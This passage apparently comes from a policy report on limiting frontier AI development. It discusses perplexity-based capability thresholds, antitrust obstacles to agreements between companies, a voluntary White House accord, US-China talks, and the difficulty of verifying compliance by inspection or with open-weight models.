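Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and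 0.68, where that mean would be about 50%.

A limit based on perplexity, unlike one based on tests of particular skills, can apply before anyone knows what new abilities a model will have. But perplexity doesn't capture improvements from later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score much the same despite almost three years of progress between them, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

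Companies' scores are also hard to compare because they depend on the training data, the test text and how a model divides words into tokens. OpenAI's main figures come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them. Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems and wants to use perplexity alongside other measures. He has not proposed a specific first limit or a date for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

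### Agreements between companies

Developers could adopt a limit together without waiting for Congress, but antitrust law makes this risky. It generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements hurt customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Sharing safety methods and test results is probably less legally risky than agreeing on launch dates. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law or impose the limit itself.

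The White House has helped companies make a looser agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Altman links OpenAI's perplexity proposal to the companies' promise under the accord to set safety standards.

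The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court. In the SAFE/UNSAFE race, a promise that rivals believe can be enough without enforcement if the risk of disaster is above 67%. Below that, each developer gains by breaking its promise.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomes the accord but argues that one company backing out of its promises is enough to endanger the public. If six companies each independently had a 90% chance of keeping their word, the chance that all six would do so is about 53%. Outside auditors who published their findings could improve those odds by making it harder to break a promise unnoticed.

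### Developers outside the rules

A strict American law could shift the most dangerous work to other countries. According to InfoCom, Amodei's answer to the worry about China is to protect the American lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access from China to data centres, and making it harder to steal American models or train on their outputs. These measures wouldn't impose the alignment tax on Chinese developers, but they would reduce how far it sets back a careful American developer in the race.

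An agreement with China could make developers in both countries bear the alignment tax. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on advanced AI, and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither step limits what developers may do. Wiblin thinks stronger export controls would improve the American position in treaty negotiations, since the United States could offer to relax them.

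Each side would need to know that the other was keeping its promises, and some promises are much easier to check than others. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An inspector could measure a model's perplexity by running it on a secret text, if the developer handed over the right model. But a promise to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model would be almost impossible to check from outside, because the developer could secretly use the model to write code for its successor.

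Embedded evaluators could check this inside a company, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. American developers already restrict what friendly evaluators can see in order to protect trade secrets, so they would be very unlikely to admit Chinese ones. Fist and colleagues therefore want governments to speed up work on technology that would let countries check compliance without trusting each other. Faster checks would also make an agreement more stable, since slow detection can undermine a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

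Open-weight models are even harder to cover. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that run a model as a service, and no shutdown order can recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a rule has to bind the developer before it publishes the model. Governments could look for large training runs by tracking computing power and energy use, as OpenAI suggested in 2023, but better training methods make such runs smaller and harder to detect. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a run that needs a 100-megawatt data centre today would need only about 12 megawatts in three years, even if chips became no more efficient.
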